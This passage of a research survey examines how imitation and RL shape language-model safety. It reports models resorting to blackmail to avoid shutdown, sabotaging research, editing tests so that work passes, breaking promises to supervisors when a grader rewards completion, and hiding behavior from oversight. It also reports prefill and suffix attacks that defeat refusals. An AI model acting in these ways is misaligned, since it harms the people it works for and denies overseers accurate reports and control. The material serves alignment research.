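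Neither imitation nor RL easily teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. RL scores the model's own responses, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalize. Training a model on the states it reaches by itself therefore gives little protection when somebody else puts it in a different state, for example by writing the start of its answer.

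Wang and colleagues, who had improved a base model's performance in mathematics by prescribing the first tokens of its responses, tried the same method on refusals. They gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones with similar wording. An apologetic opening made it refuse both kinds, including a harmless question about stopping a computer program. With the opening that had helped in mathematics, the model reasoned about the request first and refused more selectively, much like Olmo's post-trained versions. But changing only the punctuation and spacing of that opening raised the rate of harmful responses to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4%.

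The base model had therefore already learned several styles of responding to requests, and small details determined which one it used. This supports the elicitation view for refusals. It also shows that relying on elicitation for safety is dangerous, because making a good style more likely doesn't remove the bad ones.

### Examples of recovery

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training deeper by adding what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful instruction, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal r. Training minimizes

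$$-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

so the model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply. They used 256 such examples, with k equal to zero half the time and between 1 and 100 otherwise. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers. The table shows how often four attacks then produced harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Before | After |
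|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding an optimized string of text to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's win rate against an older model in a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection was strongest against the attacks most similar to the new examples, since 5 and 40 tokens are within the range used in training. The improvement under different sampling settings is more relevant to drift, because in that attack the model gets past its usual refusal by chance, without anyone writing the start of its answer. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety training.

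Recovery examples resemble the data that DAgger collects, because both pair off-course states with corrections. DAgger finds those states by running the learner, while Qi and colleagues made theirs by cutting off prepared harmful answers, then attached refusals as the corrections. Their method is closer to Pomerleau's shifted camera images. As with those images, the correction is easy to supply, because refusing is right however much of a harmful answer the model has already written. DAgger's guarantee depends on repeatedly collecting states from the current learner, so it doesn't cover this method.

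Artificial starts are useful for defending against attackers because a model that nearly always refuses would rarely produce a harmful opening by itself, so DAgger would collect few examples of one. They are less suited to an agent on a long task, since a developer can't list in advance all the odd situations the agent will get into. Stopping also isn't always the right response. An agent halfway through moving a company's records might do more damage by quitting than by finishing.

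### Teaching reasons as well as actions

No set of examples can cover every situation, so developers need training that generalizes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from company emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models in this role resorted to blackmail.

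Kutasov and colleagues traced this mainly to a gap in Claude 4's alignment data, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas involved an agent using tools. They argue that when alignment training doesn't cover a situation well, a model reverts to patterns learned in pretraining. For a story about an AI facing shutdown, those patterns may come from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

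They first tried the obvious remedy of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried a dataset in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests, in which the model had opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

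| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% figure is surprising because every example in that dataset showed the assistant refusing almost exactly what the test tempted it to do, yet the model still misbehaved about two-thirds as often as before. So examples don't fully constrain behavior, even in situations very similar to the ones they show. Training on responses that also explained the assistant's values worked much better.

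Explanations may help because an action alone is consistent with many rules. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a rule against harming people, or a rule to ignore gossip in emails. Explaining the action excludes more of the wrong rules, much as longer demonstrations exclude more wrong policies in Foster's theorem. This is an interpretation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

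Training on the advice data also improved behavior in other situations, giving the best overall result on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Training on the similar dilemmas lowered the score on the original tests but did not reduce misconduct on held-out audits, so it mainly made the tests less useful for finding problems. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

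The advice and dilemma datasets are hard to compare because they differed both in the situations they described and in how Claude wrote the responses. For the advice data, Claude revised each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so most of the benefit came from revising the responses. Applying the same revision to the dilemma data would show how much the change of situation contributed.

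Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later RL on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. The texts seem to have changed the model's predictions of how an AI would act, though they contained no demonstrations in the usual sense. Such a change matters most where demonstrations are missing.

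All these tests placed the model in the dilemma from the start. They therefore measure how well good conduct generalizes to an unfamiliar situation, but they don't show whether a long task would have led the model into that dilemma.

Other results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about aligned AI did not carry over to realistic chat and agent tests. Both the documents and the later training differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI's model was later trained on reasoning, while Anthropic's experiment used RL on harmlessness, which could itself have helped preserve the effect.

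Training directly against known failures does sometimes generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents developed training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery, using several benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the problems on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kutasov's result, because generalizing from one deception test to another is a smaller step than generalizing from resisting blackmail to behaving well overall.

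Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the methods described there had evidently not solved this problem.

### What later training erases

A model's good conduct must also last through later training. Fine-tuning on a new task can damage older abilities, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and the RL runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained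 dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task.

RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its responses to the *new* task had moved from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. A simple curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

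A smaller experiment with images of handwritten digits shows why the methods differ. The network only had to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of a 4. Suppose the network gives the label 4 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 20%, and odd digits the remaining 20%. RL can reach full accuracy by raising 4 to 75% and 8 to 25%, which keeps their ratio the same. SFT on examples that always use the label 8 has to move almost all the probability to 8, which is no more accurate.

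RL therefore tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while SFT moves the model toward whatever its examples contain. Reducing forgetting doesn't require RL, however. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, the network forgot even less than it did under RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. This suggests that developers can reduce forgetting under SFT by choosing demonstrations close to what the model would already write.

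Shenfeld and colleagues measured general knowledge and skills, not conduct. Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on conduct, although they tested only SFT. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. None of the three tasks weakened Gemma's safety training much.

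They then modified the training loss to limit changes to the first five tokens of each response. With this loss, Llama's harmful-response rate stayed at or below 3.2% on all three tasks. Its summaries were nearly as good as with ordinary SFT, but its mathematics score was about 4 points lower. The method also reduced the damage from deliberate attacks. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT.

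Staying close to the starting model keeps conduct good only if that model already behaved well. A model that refuses in chats but misbehaves as an agent could keep both habits through long RL training on programming. This is a reason to improve conduct before that training, as Anthropic did with its documents about the constitution.

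## Alignment training by reward

RL on mathematics or programming can change how a model behaves even when its developers intend only to improve its skills. The effects they should expect depend partly on whether RL elicits existing abilities or creates new ones.

If RL mainly changes the probabilities of existing behaviors, a reward could make a rare bad tendency common. A developer could look for such tendencies before RL by sampling many responses. If RL instead combines known steps into strategies that the model would practically never have produced, sampling won't reveal those strategies in advance, so checks made before RL can't rule them out.

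### A trait that starts at 0.1%

Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses to some prompt have an unwanted trait, such as cheating on a test. Those responses earn a reward of 1, all the others earn 0, and the KL penalty has a strength of β = 0.1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its final rate q satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times e^{10} \approx 22$$

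This gives a final rate of about 96%. A tester who sampled 3,000 responses before RL would have a 95% chance of seeing the trait at least once, so a check at this level is practical.

Much rarer traits can also become common. With the same penalty, a trait that starts at one in 22,000 responses ends at 50%, and a tester needs about 66,000 responses to find it beforehand. With β = 0.05, a trait that starts at one in 485 million could reach 50%, and no tester could find it. But the RL run would almost certainly never sample that trait either, so it couldn't reinforce it. A tester who wants to see everything that RL might reinforce therefore needs to sample about as many responses as the RL run will.

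The 96% figure also depends on the assumption that every response without the trait fails. The table gives results from the same formula for other success rates, with β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 0.1%.

| Success rate with the trait | Success rate without it | Final rate of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 96% |
| 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.12% |

If honest attempts succeed just 1% of the time, successful honest responses outnumber cheating ones ten to one, and RL raises the probability of both. Cheating is therefore most likely to take over on tasks that the model can't do honestly, such as when a bug is too hard for it to fix but it can edit the tests.

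The lower rows understate cheating, because the formula lets the model pick out exactly its correct responses. A real model often can't tell which of its attempts will succeed, and can only favor approaches that succeed more often. If it can change only how often it cheats, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the difference between the success rates with and without cheating. Cheating then reaches 95% in the second row instead of 9%. In the last row it reaches only 0.27%, but without a KL penalty it would reach 100%, even though cheating raises the success rate there by only 10 points.

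The assumption that each prompt has its own policy also fails in real training. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if it learns to cheat on impossible tasks, it may start cheating on possible ones.

### How a trait spreads during training

The formula describes where training would end, but real runs usually stop earlier. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact expression for the effect of a single update. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response, T its average over the model's responses, and ω the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

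$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes a population. The first term is positive when the update favors responses with more of the trait, whatever the reason. The second term measures how the score of the same response changes. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

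When a response either has the trait or lacks it, the first term becomes

$$q(1-q)(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

where q is the trait's current rate, and $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average values of ω with and without the trait. If these averages differ by 0.1, one update adds 0.01 percentage points to a trait at 0.1% but 2.5 points to a trait at 50%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for single responses, whose growth is proportional to their current probability.

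Slow early growth makes a trait easy to miss. If every update multiplied the trait's odds of appearing in a response by 1.1, it would need about 24 updates to rise from 0.1% to 1%, then 48 more to reach 50% and another 32 to reach 96%. A developer who tested the model after 24 updates would see the trait in only one response in a hundred.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on *sycophancy*, here the tendency to adopt an answer because the user suggests it. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. In runs where they were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The sum of the equation's first term over all the updates closely matched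 the measured change.

In this experiment, copying the suggestion often earned the reward, so the model had learned a useful shortcut. The team's simulation shows that a trait can also spread when it has no effect on the reward. The trait tended to occur in the same responses as a quality that raised the reward, so it became more common as RL favored those responses. A trait that no response had at the start could not spread.

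The Price equation is more useful for explaining how a trait spread than for predicting which traits the next update will favor, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

A developer who finds a rare trait before RL also can't tell from its rate alone whether RL will make it more common or eliminate it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models from scratch on puzzle games in which a player whose tool keeps failing should eventually try another. When switching tools was rare in the training data, RL made it rarer still, even though it was the right move. With four to eight times the training budget, RL did teach the model to switch. Near the boundary between these outcomes, each run learned to switch under every rule of the game or under none.

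In other experiments, researchers plant a trait in the model before RL. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that ordinary RL can amplify planted behaviors. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that RL amplified a planted tendency to behave differently under oversight, while a control model without planted traits mostly showed no such behavior. These results support checking a model for such traits before RL, but they don't show how often ordinary pretraining produces similar ones.

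### Strategies that no earlier test would find

The experiments on invented tasks support the worry about new strategies. After RL, Abdulsalam's small transformer solved problems at difficulty levels where it had always failed before, so sampling complete solutions beforehand would not have shown that it could learn to solve them.

The same could happen with a harmful task of 100 steps, where raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% turns almost certain failure into frequent success. If the task were breaking into a computer network, a tester who sampled 1,000 attempts from the model before RL would probably conclude that it couldn't do it.

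That tester could have measured each step separately, and the high accuracy on each would have shown that a modest improvement could make the attack feasible. Checks before RL can therefore give some warning of new combinations, provided the tester has thought of the strategy. This is harder when every step is harmless on its own. Reading a file, editing a test and reporting that all tests pass are ordinary parts of programming, but together they can amount to fraud, and no list of the model's skills would single out that combination.

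Developers therefore also need to test the model during training, whether RL creates abilities or only elicits them. Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring traits that the reward doesn't target throughout the run. Developers can then catch a strategy while it is still uncommon, as Abdulsalam's shortcuts were early in RL.

### Learning what the grader wants

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and a model is *reward-seeking* if its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A change to reward-seeking is hard to detect even with frequent tests, because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

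In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about these preferences. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other's said the reverse. The more closely the copies' behavior followed the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model was.

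The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
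|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The early checkpoint wasn't reliably honest either, as it broke the promise well over 40% of the time without the documents. The clearest change during RL is that the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

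To check whether later checkpoints simply respond more strongly to any documents, Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents that set users against developers and didn't involve the grader. Across 14 coding tests, which measured choices such as what kind of quotation marks to use, responses to these documents changed comparatively little during training. The tendency to side with the grader rose on average, though the amount varied by test. Separately, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

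These o3 checkpoints are not the released model, which had safety training. Some models also recognized the conflict as a test, which weakens the method. One sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward this, so a reward-seeking model can pass the test.

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in the new cases too. Training can then teach the model more about graders without changing why it behaves well.

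More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking, according to *Physics of RL*, a post that studies the question with a mathematical toy model.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each successful update multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.1. Over 100 updates in one environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and the odds of a general habit of working out what the grader rewards would both rise by a factor of about 13,800. If the 100 updates are split equally among ten environments, the trick gets only ten of them and its odds rise by a factor of about 2.6, while the habit's odds still rise by about 13,800. This assumes that the habit carries over fully from one environment to the others.

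In the post's toy model, reward-seeking that started out less likely could still dominate by the end of training if there was enough additional variety. A plot of the variety needed against the starting probability, with both on logarithmic scales, was close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required the variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

A model that tried to do what its developers wanted would also succeed across many environments if the grader always rewarded that behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favor, and that developers can make the intended motivations nearly as successful. One method is *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to request the behavior that earns reward. If the instructions allow cheating, a model that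 cheats isn't disobeying them. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that can still generalize badly.

Most arguments about which traits RL favors are still qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait grow. The framework is meant to show which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause. The team tested it on several RL training setups.

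### Whether reward erodes human-like aims

Some AI safety researchers, including Steven Byrnes, expect RL to do broader damage. They think language models get their roughly human aims from imitation. A model trained on human writing keeps promises where people would keep them, without calculating whether doing so is useful. Rewarding an outcome strengthens whatever reasoning led to it, and reasoning that ignores inconvenient promises will sometimes succeed more often. With enough RL, single-minded pursuit of results would replace the aims that came from imitation. Good behavior in today's chatbots would then be poor evidence about future systems that get more of their ability from RL.

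One reply to the claim that all RL favors ruthlessness is that RL doesn't have to reward outcomes alone. In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one commenter points out that a reward can depend on the means as well as the end, and another suggests adding a score for how well the whole chain of reasoning fits the model's constitution. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover RL that checks only the final answer. A judge of reasoning is also another grader, so a reward-seeking model could learn to write reasoning that scores well.

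A different reply relies on RL reinforcing only what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations can be rewarded. If a model approaches nearly every task considerately, ruthless reasoning seldom appears in its samples and is seldom rewarded. This gives more protection on tasks where considerate attempts often succeed, because ruthless ones then have little advantage. If considerate attempts always fail, ruthlessness could take over even if it appears in only 0.1% of samples.

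The two sides also disagree about what RL does to the characters a model learned from human text. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* accepts that weak RL may look like choosing among these characters, but argues that strong RL finds strategies that match no human character. Its main evidence is that the model's written reasoning can become less readable under strong RL.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) supports that observation. It cites the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose model switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. A penalty for this made the text more readable but lowered performance. The paper also proves, within its own model of training, that limiting drift from human language reduces the expected reward. Still, a model could reason kindly or ruthlessly in any language or mixture of languages, so the loss of readable language is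 only weak evidence about its aims, though it makes them harder to check.

Højmark's promise test is more direct evidence for erosion, because the model's conduct itself came to depend on the grader. Shenfeld's work on forgetting and *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that RL can leave much of the earlier training in place, but neither shows that good aims would last through a long RL run that rewarded only correct code.

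Human-like aims aren't always good. Human writing includes blackmailers and frauds, and RL could make their behavior more common in a model without adding any new behavior. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that pretraining biases later learning toward behavior that people can understand, but doubts that this is enough to make superintelligent AI safe.

RL can also strengthen good behavior when the reward measures it. OpenAI reported broad improvements on alignment tests after RL on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B behaved better in subject areas not covered in training and was better able to resist prompts designed to give it a harmful persona. The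 effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.
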